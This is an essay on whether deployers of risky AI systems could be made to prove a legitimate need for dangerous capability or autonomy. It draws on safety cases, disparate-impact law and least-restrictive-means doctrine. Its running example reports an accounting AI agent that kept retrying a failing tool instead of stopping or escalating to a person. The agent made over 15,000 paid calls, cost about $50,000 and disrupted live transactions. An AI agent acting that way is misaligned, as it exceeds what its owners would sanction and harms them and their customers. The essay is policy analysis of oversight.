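# Could deployers of risky AI be made to prove that it is necessary?

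## What it means to make a deployer prove need

A necessity burden is a deployer's duty to prove that a legitimate purpose requires a risky feature of an AI system, and that no safer option would achieve that purpose. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, which may or may not have developed the underlying model. The risky feature may be the system's capability (what it can do) or its autonomy (how much it may do without a person's approval). In most places, the law lets a firm use an AI system unless someone shows that the system is harmful or unlawful. Most proposals to reverse that default would require proof of safety, and a necessity burden would add proof of need.

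One deployment will serve as the example. A financial-services company gave an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions through software tools, the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to its billing databases. One record held a corrupted value, and the formatting tool the agent used to handle it failed. The agent kept retrying instead of stopping or handing the problem to a person. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, and blames the lack of a spending ceiling that would have halted the agent.

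### Three rules for one agent

What the company had to prove before switching the agent on depends on the rule in force.

| Rule | Who must prove something | What they must prove | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted unless shown harmful | A regulator or an injured party | The agent has done harm or will do it | The agent runs |
| Permitted once shown safe | The company | The risk of a runaway loop stays under a set limit | The agent stays off |
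| Permitted once shown safe and needed | The company | The same, and also that the job requires write access and no less risky arrangement would do | The agent stays off, or runs without write access |

Under the rule in the top row, nobody examines the agent until it has caused a loss, and only then can a less risky design count against the company. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American courts find a product defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The reasoning goes back to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is at fault when B < PL, that is, when the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a spending ceiling costs $500 to install and a runaway loop costs $50,000. Leaving out the ceiling is then a fault if the chance of a loop is above 1 per cent. Ordinarily, the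 injured party has to make this case in court, and better records help mainly with that. Google's payment protocol for agents preserves what each participant saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), which is useful in a dispute but does not stop a purchase that the owner never approved.

American policy on the most capable models formally follows the same default. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the administration's other steps since April 2026 add up to licensing in practice. A reform can keep the default even if it lets the state stop a release. The draft bill described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic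 Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) would let the government block a model only if it finds that the model imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts aviation regulators, who treat a system as invalid until someone demonstrates otherwise, with AI governance, which assumes a deployment is valid until something goes wrong. Moving AI to the aviation default would bring in the middle row of the table but not the bottom one. A company that kept the agent's write access and added a tested ceiling could pass a safety review without explaining why the agent had to write to the billing databases at all.

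### The four questions

A deployer under a necessity burden has to answer four questions:

1. What purpose does the deployment serve, and is that purpose legitimate?
2. Does the risky feature serve the purpose?
3. Would something less risky serve it as well?
4. Is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards, worth bearing for that purpose?

For the ledger agent, the purpose is accurate accounts. A deployer who gives the purpose as "running an autonomous accounting agent" is describing the means, which rules out every alternative before anyone compares them. The agent needs write access only if it is to make corrections itself, since it can flag anomalies with read access alone. The next step is to consider the alternatives. The agent could propose corrections for a clerk to approve, it could write to a copy of the database, or a conventional script could handle the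 common errors and leave the rest to people. The company might have a good reason to reject these, such as anomalies arriving faster than its clerks can clear them before the books close, but it would have to show the figures.

The words "as well" in the third question matter because almost any system has a safer but worse substitute. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a definition that deals with this, though its purpose is to limit the tests that regulators may impose on developers. Under that definition, an evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome, ignoring negligible differences in what the two reveal. Applied to deployers, the definition would mean that a safer option defeats the claim of need only if it does the job about as well.

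The questions apply to individual features, so the company might keep the agent but lose the write access. A deployer who passes the first three questions can still fail the last if the only workable method is too dangerous for what it achieves.

### Producing evidence and persuading the decision-maker

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. If the ledger company asserts that clerks cannot keep up but files no figures on volumes or staffing, it loses on that point without any weighing of evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker or lose, which matters when the official is still unsure after seeing the evidence. The law also has to set how sure the official must be, for example that need is more likely than not, or a stricter standard.

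A legislature can place the two burdens on different parties, which greatly changes the rule's effect. If the company must only produce a justification and the regulator must then refute it, the company can keep the agent running by submitting enough documentation. Many rules that seem to reverse the default require little more than this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deployment, but does not require them to get anyone's agreement. In the credit and insurance cases, they must also send the results to the authorities.

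A plan under discussion in the US Senate in September 2026 would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That is plainly a burden of production. The plan leaves open whether it is also a burden of persuasion, which depends on what happens if the proof is unconvincing and on what counts as "reasonable". Reuters could not establish the meaning of "reasonable", according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

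### Proving safety and proving need

Evidence about whether a system is safe tells a regulator very little about whether it is needed, and vice versa. An agent locked in a test environment, producing reconciliations that nobody reads, is safe but useless. An agent that disconnects infected machines from a hospital's network during a cyberattack might be needed because no human is fast enough to replace it, but a wrong decision could shut down a ward.

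The usual way to prove safety is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method, which six British industries use, to advanced AI. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and argues that each is sufficiently improbable. It can argue that the system is incapable of causing them, that safeguards would stop it, that it behaves as intended even though it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The ledger agent's developer could argue that the agent is incapable of moving money because its credentials don't allow it, and could cite the spending ceiling as a safeguard. An evaluator then reads the case alongside a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion, and auditors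 can have the approval revoked if new evidence undermines the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also calls for review throughout a system's life.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a regulatory duty. Developers would have to show proactively that their activities keep risk below thresholds set by the regulator, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread and significant increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The list gives no time period for these figures, so whoever drafts the rule would have to add one. Developers would offer evidence from the model's outputs, internals and training, and about their own security, safety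 culture and readiness for emergencies. The proposal is based on nuclear regulation, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) calls for the same shift. It objects that companies' voluntary scaling policies presume a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, to be safe until auditors show that it is dangerous.

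None of this requires the developer to show need. Once the risk is under the threshold, the developer may proceed even for a trivial reason or none. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would score every deployment on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, but not on need.

One reason to ask about need even when the risk is low is that low risks add up. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. If a hundred deployments each carry that risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A regulator could tighten the threshold as deployments multiply, but that would exclude the hospital's agent along with the idle one, because only a question about need distinguishes them.

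### Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing scheme

The closest existing proposal is "unlawfulness by default", which two law professors, Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden and Frank Pasquale of Cornell, described in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). Developers would first assess the risk of their own system and certify the result. If the assessment showed high risk, they would have to apply for approval to a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, and the system would remain unlawful until they had justified it.

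Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, worked this up into a licence. Before deployment a firm must demonstrate five things about its system:

- security
- non-discrimination
- accuracy
- appropriateness
- correctability

They fill in these headings with the principles of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. The firm would have to show, among other things, that the system has a lawful basis, that it respects people's expectations and does not manipulate them, and that it uses only the data its purpose requires. The full justification or a summary would be public, so that people could use it to contest decisions. Audits and licence renewals would follow, because a firm can promise compliance and later fall short of it.

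The scheme would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices. One suggested trigger is that more than a million people use a system or are affected by it. Smaller firms and milder uses would come later, if at all. But Malgieri and Pasquale are rightly uneasy about relying on size, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm with few staff. They suggest lighter duties for small firms but reject outright exemptions.

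They distrust after-the-fact penalties for several reasons. Most abuses never come to light because the systems are opaque. Regulators have far less money than the firms they supervise, and litigation takes years to produce a precedent. Large companies treat modest fines as a cost of doing business, and some wrongs are too serious for compensation. Their most original point is that once users depend on a product, a regulator can do harm either by banning it or by leaving it alone. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and against ChatGPT in 2023, many users were distressed at losing them. Regulators avoid this dilemma if they decide before launch.

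Of the four questions, the scheme handles purpose well. A health-care provider could get a licence to infer early Parkinson's disease from the way people move a computer mouse, but a firm that meant to use the result to discriminate could not. The scheme also covers fit, since the firm must prove that its algorithm is accurate for the job. It addresses residual risk only through examples. Malgieri and Pasquale would allow facial recognition against terrorists but not for ticketing speeders, which is a judgement of proportion, and they give no method for judging the cases in between.

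The scheme's largest gap is on the third question. It does require firms to show necessity, but almost always for data. For example, an employer choosing the best candidate does not need to know applicants' religion or marital status, so it may not collect that information. Malgieri and Pasquale add that firms should stop using algorithms their declared purposes no longer require, which comes close to a necessity test for the system itself. But they do not require the applicant to compare its system with a less capable model, a less autonomous one, or no AI at all. The ledger company could therefore satisfy all five headings with an accurate, secure and correctable agent, and keep the agent's write access without ever having to justify it.

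### Models from law and engineering

Three older bodies of rules supply parts for a fuller test. One is disparate impact, the US doctrine under which a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the party using it can justify it. It provides a tested way to divide the burdens of proof between the two sides.

Under a least-restrictive-means test, a court upholds a measure that limits a right only if no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. Courts mostly apply such tests to governments, and a necessity burden would hold private deployers to a similar standard.

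ALARP is the duty in British safety law to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and ALARA is the duty in radiation protection to keep it "as low as reasonably achievable". Engineers and inspectors use them to decide when someone who creates a risk may stop adding safeguards.

### The case for the burden and the case against it

The main argument for the burden is that the deployer knows most. The ledger company knew how many anomalies it had, what its clerks could handle and which permissions it had granted, while an outsider would have learned of the arrangement only when it failed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides the evidence similarly, with providers documenting capabilities and known limits and deployers justifying the local use. Need depends mostly on local use. The deployer's knowledge is therefore a reason to make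 it produce the evidence, but a poor reason to take its word, since it also gains most from overstating its needs.

The other argument is that money cannot repair some harms, and penalties after the event work mainly through money. This is persuasive for deaths or wrongful denials of liberty, but weak for the ledger agent, whose owner chose the risk and got the $50,000 bill. If irreparable harm is the reason for requiring proof of need, the requirement should apply only to a fairly small class of systems.

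Requiring deployers to prove need would deprive people of some benefits. Refusing or delaying a system also harms people, such as patients who would have had an earlier diagnosis, and they seldom find out. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful system but none for turning away a useful one, so they will tend to err towards refusal.

Critics can also object to officials deciding what people need. Software firms do not have to prove that the world needs another accounting program, and users often discover what a general-purpose tool is good for only after its release. The regulator can partly answer this objection by accepting any lawful purpose the deployer names and examining only the means. For example, whether reconciling a ledger requires write access is an engineering question, and an official can rule on it without deciding what people need. The objection still largely applies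 to the fourth question, because judging whether a residual risk is worth bearing requires a view of how much the purpose matters.

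## Deciding when the burden arises and who must prove what

A rule that made every deployer prove need would overwhelm officials with applications for spelling checkers and shopping recommendations. The US doctrine of disparate impact is narrower, requiring an employer to justify a hiring practice only after someone shows that it excludes one group more than another. Courts have applied the doctrine since 1971, leaving a long record of what happens when the meaning of "necessity" changes or the burden of proof shifts to the other side.

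### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how a case unfolds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that an alternative would serve the same ends with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

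These terms come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Housing and credit law have followed the same order but use different words for the justification.

The plaintiff has to identify a particular practice, which is often the hardest part. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice behind 1.5 million claims, because thousands of managers had used their own judgement. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that a practice is easier to identify in software, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone and an expert can rerun it with altered inputs. In May 2025, a federal court described AI screening by Workday, a hiring software firm, as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

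A burden to prove necessity needs the same precision. A regulator who wants to question the ledger agent from the first section should have to name its write access as the risky feature. The company would then have to justify only that permission, not automated accounting in general.

### How the meaning of "necessity" moved

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power station where Black employees worked only in the labour department, whose best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. To enter another department, workers needed a high school diploma and had to pass two aptitude tests. King and Wang's *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* reports that 58 per cent of white employees and 6 per cent of Black employees passed the tests, citing a decision of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job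 discrimination. The lower courts found no discriminatory motive and ruled for the company. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a practice with such effects was unlawful, whatever the motive, unless the employer could justify it.

The Court called business necessity the "touchstone", which suggests that the employer could not do without the practice, but it also spoke of a "manifest relationship" to the job, which suggests only that the practice is relevant. Much of the later argument has been over which of these the employer must prove to justify the practice.

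The same year, a federal appeals court took the stricter view in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, requiring the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact. Several other appeals courts followed. In 1975, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Supreme Court remarked in passing that once an employer had shown job-relatedness, the plaintiff could still point to an alternative. That remark became the third step, and it shifted most of the work of finding alternatives to plaintiffs, who had the least information.

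*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) further reduced the employer's burden to one of production, leaving the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress returned the burden of persuasion on necessity to the employer. On alternatives, the Act restored the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Courts had disagreed about what that law was, and the Act did not resolve the disagreement.

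Some courts therefore continued to treat alternatives as part of the employer's own proof. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company had banned its delivery drivers from having beards. The ban disproportionately affected Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving painful or impossible. The company lost because it had not shown that a milder policy would fail, and the court thought the company could easily have allowed a medical exception.

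This history shows why anyone drafting a necessity burden should define "necessary". The ledger company could show in one paragraph that write access has a manifest relationship to its accounts. To meet the *Lorillard* standard, it would have to explain why a clerk could not approve the agent's corrections.

### What federal agencies and courts did in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact as a theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, saying they push employers into race-based decisions. Under its reading, employers need only show that a practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose", in the words of a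 Justice Department press release. Plaintiffs must both prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. Aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed lawful.

This gives "necessity" almost its weakest possible meaning, and it requires every plaintiff to supply an alternative instead of treating the alternative as a second way to win. The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute.

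Other agencies have also abandoned disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its credit rules in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect in July, and the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a pending suit to overturn it. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

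In October, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. A group of parents alleges that a race-neutral policy is meant to disadvantage Asian American children, who were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. Balingit (2026) explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the justices will decide whether such a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. That question is about intent, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the answer could affect disparate impact in employment.

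The objection about race-based decisions doesn't obviously apply to AI risk, since a deployer can reduce an agent's permissions without classifying anyone. A more relevant development is that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Kim and Eisler think a lack of data already stops more claims against algorithms than any defect in the law does. If nobody can show a disparity, employers don't have to justify their practices. A legislature that wants a necessity burden to last should therefore put the reporting duties it depends on in the statute, so that an agency can't drop them by a vote.

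### Why catastrophic risk needs a different trigger

The doctrine works as a filter because a disparity can be measured from decisions already made. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that anyone with a log of the decisions and the applicants' demographic data can compute the selection rates. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of 500 men and 35 per cent of 500 women. The gap of 15 percentage points is nearly five times its standard error of about 3 points, so chance is a poor explanation, and these thousand decisions are enough to shift the burden.

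There is no such log for a catastrophe that has not happened. If n independent deployments pass without one, the record can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. Wasil and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below that would take about 300,000 independent deployments without a catastrophe, and copies of one model are not independent, because they share its faults. Developers would also have replaced the model many times before the record was long enough.

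The trigger for a necessity burden therefore has to be something observable that tends to go with danger. There are at least five candidates, and each would impose the burden on some safe systems and miss some dangerous ones.

| Trigger | Catches needlessly | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A measured dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into networks | A highly capable model that only summarises meetings | Damage done with ordinary skills, and capabilities that testers failed to draw out |
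| Training compute | A very large model in a harmless job | A small model trained to imitate a large one, or an older model with powerful tools |
| Number of people affected | A popular spelling checker | A system with a single user who works with pathogens |
| A listed use, such as hiring or credit | A tool that only schedules job interviews | Any use that the drafters did not foresee |
| An incident | A careful firm that reports small faults | The first catastrophe |

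An incident is the trigger closest to a disparity, because it is an effect that somebody can point to. This trigger suits harms that money can repair. After the ledger agent's $50,000 loop, for example, a regulator could reasonably have told the company to justify write access before switching the agent back on. But waiting for an incident is indefensible where the first one may kill thousands of people. The trigger also gives firms a reason to describe incidents as routine faults, so it works only alongside a duty to report incidents and a penalty for concealing them.

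A capability test comes next closest, because it measures an actual property of the model before anyone suffers harm. But need depends on the deployment as well as the model. If a model can break into networks, a capability trigger alone would put the burden on every firm that uses it to write marketing copy. Adding a second condition, that the deployer has given the model access through which it could use the capability, removes most of those cases. A developer that runs the test itself also has little reason to look hard for a high score if that score will bring a burden, which is an argument for letting the regulator set the method.

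Training compute is easy to count and hard to dispute, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through.

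A count of people becomes large only after launch, when users already depend on the product. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted regulators to decide before then, so their suggested trigger of a million people would in many cases come too late. A list of uses is clear in advance, but firms can avoid it by relabelling their tools. A firm can call a tool that ranks job applicants an "inbox organiser", and recruiters would still read the applications in ranked order.

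None of the five would have covered the ledger agent before its loss unless someone had listed bookkeeping. For agents, a list of permissions, including write access to live financial systems, would work better than a list of industries.

A drafter can use two triggers in sequence. The first would be easy to apply, such as compute or a listed use, and would oblige the firm to run tests and file the results. A bad result, or an incident, would then bring the full burden of persuasion. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 deployments are dangerous, that the first trigger catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the rest, and that the tests flag 90 per cent of the dangerous deployments tested and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Regulators would receive 1,080 filings. About 130 deployers would have to prove need, 81 of them with dangerous systems, and 19 dangerous systems would be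 missed. Testing all 10,000 would miss only 10, but it would take nine times as many tests and put the burden on 495 harmless deployments. Using the first trigger to reduce testing is probably worth nine more missed systems if they are billing agents, but probably not if they are models that could help someone make a pathogen, because the harm from a miss would be much greater.

The regulator should have to prove that a trigger applies, just as a plaintiff has to prove the disparity. Otherwise the filter would be useless, because every firm would first have to prove that it was not risky enough to have to prove necessity. If a firm withholds its test results, however, the regulator should be able to treat it as having failed the tests.

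### Who looks for the alternative

Since 1975, the law has mostly left plaintiffs to find alternatives. King and Wang, lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, found no case in nearly sixty years of Title VII litigation that a plaintiff had won by showing an alternative. Only a handful of cases had even reached that question.

Plaintiffs failed in similar ways. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin*, applicants who had failed a written test proposed a multiple-choice or commercial examination instead, and the court dismissed these proposals as assertions without data. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles*, an expert for the Hispanic auditors said that candidates with Spanish surnames tended to do better in interviews. The court accepted that interviews would be less discriminatory but not that they would meet the city's hiring standards. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles*, the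 plaintiffs proposed returning to the county's earlier selection procedures for firefighters, and the county's own fire chief testified that recruits hired under them had been equally competent. The plaintiffs still lost, partly because the new procedure was cheaper to run. The county had also surveyed the examinations of more than 100 cities and counties.

King and Wang's count covers only court decisions, so it omits settlements and employers who changed a test to avoid a suit. The contrast with *Pizzaco* is still suggestive, though one case on different facts cannot settle the matter. The court there expected the employer to rule out alternatives, and an obvious medical exception was enough to defeat the employer's defense. The plaintiffs in the failed cases had ideas for alternatives but lacked evidence that they would work, and the employer usually held that evidence.

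Black and colleagues would make the developer search for less discriminatory models. They argue that for most prediction tasks, many models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and some produce smaller disparities than others. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In one experiment they describe, researchers varied parts of the modelling process for a criminal risk tool and found models within 1 per cent of the original's accuracy whose racial gap in selection rates was more than 10 per cent lower. At the lender Upstart, an independent monitor found several models that reduced the disparity for Black borrowers and performed about as well as the one in use. Developers already compare many candidate models, so they can check each for disparity at modest cost, while a rejected applicant lacks the data and computing power to do so.

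They propose that an employer or lender should have to show, as part of its justification, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote, although the federal government had already told employers, in guidelines from 1978, to make a reasonable effort to learn of alternatives.

#### The limits of the search

Firms might object that accuracy and equal treatment inevitably conflict. Laufer and colleagues work out when that is true. They define a model's usefulness to the firm as U = TPR − λFPR, where TPR is the share of good applicants it accepts, FPR is the share of bad applicants it accepts, and λ is the weight the firm gives to the second kind of result. If group 1 has the higher proportion of good applicants, an equally useful selection rule with no disparity exists whenever U is at or below

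U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the proportions of good applicants in each group. Suppose there are two groups of 500, with 60 per cent good applicants in one and 40 per cent in the other, and λ is 1. Then U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2, or 0.8, and a lender can claim that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable only if it scores above that. A lender that accepts 80 per cent of good borrowers and 20 per cent of bad ones scores 0.6, so it cannot make this claim. However, the formula assumes that someone already knows who will repay, so it proves that a fairer set of decisions exists, but it does not prove that anyone can train a model to make them.

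Another objection is that finding the least discriminatory rule is too hard. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best answer. They also tried a crude search on a standard income dataset, retraining a model up to 100 times on random samples and keeping the version with the smallest disparity. On average, this reduced the disparity on fresh data with no loss of usefulness. The law can therefore demand a decent search, but it should not demand the best possible result.

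The statistical problem is more serious. Developers judge a model on data they have held back from training, but in a lawsuit no such data remains because both sides have seen all of it. A plaintiff with enough freedom in designing a rule can always construct one that looks better on the existing records. For example, a rule could accept exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every later applicant. It would look perfectly accurate for the first group and perfectly equal for the second, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well on new cases, and should trust a complicated model less than a simple one.

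A regulator can make the same hindsight error after an AI incident, because anyone who has read the ledger agent's logs can write a script that handles the one corrupted value that caused the trouble. When deciding whether the company was at fault, the regulator should compare the options using only what the company could have known before launch. It should use all the evidence, including the incident, when deciding what the company may run next month.

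The starting assumption of a statistical test also determines who bears the burden of proof. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a test for whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists, and it starts by assuming that none does. If there is too little data to reject that assumption, the firm keeps its model. A necessity burden would need the opposite assumption, that a less risky option exists until the deployer shows otherwise. No amount of data can exclude every slightly better option, so the rule would also have to specify how large an improvement counts.

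The oldest complaint about this kind of burden is that nobody can prove a negative. The US housing department gave this reason in 2013 when it made plaintiffs in housing cases responsible for finding alternatives. A rule for AI can avoid this problem by dividing the work. The deployer would have to identify the obvious alternatives, test them and explain why it rejected each. A regulator or an affected person could then name one that the deployer had missed, with enough detail to make it plausible, and the deployer would have to respond. The next section covers how good an alternative must be.

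### How strong the proof should be

A simple calculation gives a starting point for deciding how sure the official must be. Let p be the probability that a deployment is acceptable, L the cost of permitting an unacceptable one, and B the cost of refusing an acceptable one. Permission has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and refusal has an expected cost of pB. Permission is the better choice when

(1 − p)L < pB, which is the same as p > L/(L + B).

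If a wrong permission is as harmful as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 50 per cent, the ordinary standard in civil cases. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as harmful, the threshold is 99 per cent.

Suppose that wrongly permitting the ledger agent costs the $50,000 in cloud charges, and that wrongly refusing it write access costs $10,000 in clerks' time. The company should then have to make the official 83 per cent sure that the deployment is acceptable. If the company caps the agent's charges at $1,000, the threshold drops to 9 per cent. Companies that add safeguards thus face a lighter burden. But at 9 per cent the company hardly has a burden, since the official must permit a deployment that is probably unacceptable. A legislature that wants deployers to prove their case should set a floor of 50 per cent.

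The calculation assumes that a deployment is either acceptable or not, that a correct decision costs nothing, and that somebody can measure L and B on the same scale. It also treats a dollar lost by a stranger as equal to a dollar saved by the deployer. That is hard to defend when one party benefits and another bears the risk, and a legislature may reasonably give the stranger's loss more weight.

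The rule also fails for catastrophes. If L is a million times B, the official must be 99.9999 per cent sure. No test or safety argument can support that figure, because the chance that the official has misread the evidence is far larger than one in a million. Applied literally, the formula would forbid every such deployment, but in practice applicants would write down whatever number it required. For risks of that size, it makes more sense to limit what the system can do, which reduces L, than to keep raising the standard of proof.

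The formula compares only full permission and refusal, but an official can usually permit a restricted version of the agent. Take L as 9, B as 1 and p as 0.95. Full permission has an expected loss of 0.45 and refusal 0.95, so under the rule the official would permit the agent. Suppose a read-only version would keep 70 per cent of the benefit B and cause only 5 per cent of the loss L. Its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.31, which is lower than either. An official should therefore compare the restricted versions before applying the threshold to the full one. Permitting the agent for a trial period would also produce evidence.

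The threshold has to apply to the four questions of a necessity burden together. If a deployer proves its answer to each question to 90 per cent and the answers are independent, the probability that all four are correct is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, the deployer would have to prove each answer to about 97 per cent. A drafter who writes "the deployer shall prove each of the following" and applies the standard to each question separately may therefore set a much lower standard for the whole without noticing.

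An official who fears blame only for bad approvals will treat B as close to zero, which raises the threshold towards certainty. The deployer chooses much of the evidence used to estimate p and will favour evidence that supports approval. The legislature can address the official's bias by fixing the ratio of L to B for each class of system, and it can reduce the deployer's bias by requiring it to file unfavourable test results along with the good ones.

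## Stating the purpose and comparing the alternatives

No matter how sure the official has to be, someone must first decide which alternatives count and how good they have to be. Courts have long done this when applying the least-restrictive-means test to governments.

### What Arkansas had to prove about a beard

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015) concerned a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas who wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The state's prisons banned beards, except quarter-inch ones for prisoners with a skin condition. Under a federal statute, the prisoner first had to show that his belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened it. He did so easily, and the prison then had to prove that refusing him was the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest.

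The prison said its interest was safety and security. Almost any prison rule furthers that a little, so the Court looked at what the prison would gain by enforcing the ban against this one man. That narrowed the prison's case to two worries, that he might hide contraband in his beard or shave it off to disguise himself.

The prison's two witnesses could not name a case of anyone hiding something in such a beard. Guards could search it, as they already searched hair and clothing, or have the prisoner run a comb through it. The prison could photograph him with and without the beard to deal with disguise. It replied that photographs would not help if a man shaved in the fields and swapped identity cards, but it let other prisoners keep moustaches, which they could shave off just as fast.

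The Court also relied on two kinds of evidence that a reviewer of AI systems could use. First, the prison tolerated the same risk elsewhere, since it allowed hair on the head longer than half an inch. Second, most states and the federal government allowed half-inch beards. Their practice did not bind Arkansas, but the prison had to give persuasive reasons for differing. A bank that says its AI agent must move money without approval should likewise have to explain why its junior staff need approval and why its competitors can operate with approvals.

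The lower courts had deferred to the prison's expertise. One judge thought it "almost preposterous" that the man could hide contraband in his beard, yet still recommended dismissing his case. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sotomayor added in a concurrence that officials need to refute only the alternatives the challenger raises, not every conceivable one. Before an AI system launches there is often no challenger, so the regulator would have to raise the alternatives.

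### How effective the alternative had to be

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes. Sites had a defence if they checked ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. Web publishers and others sued, and proposed that parents use filtering software instead.

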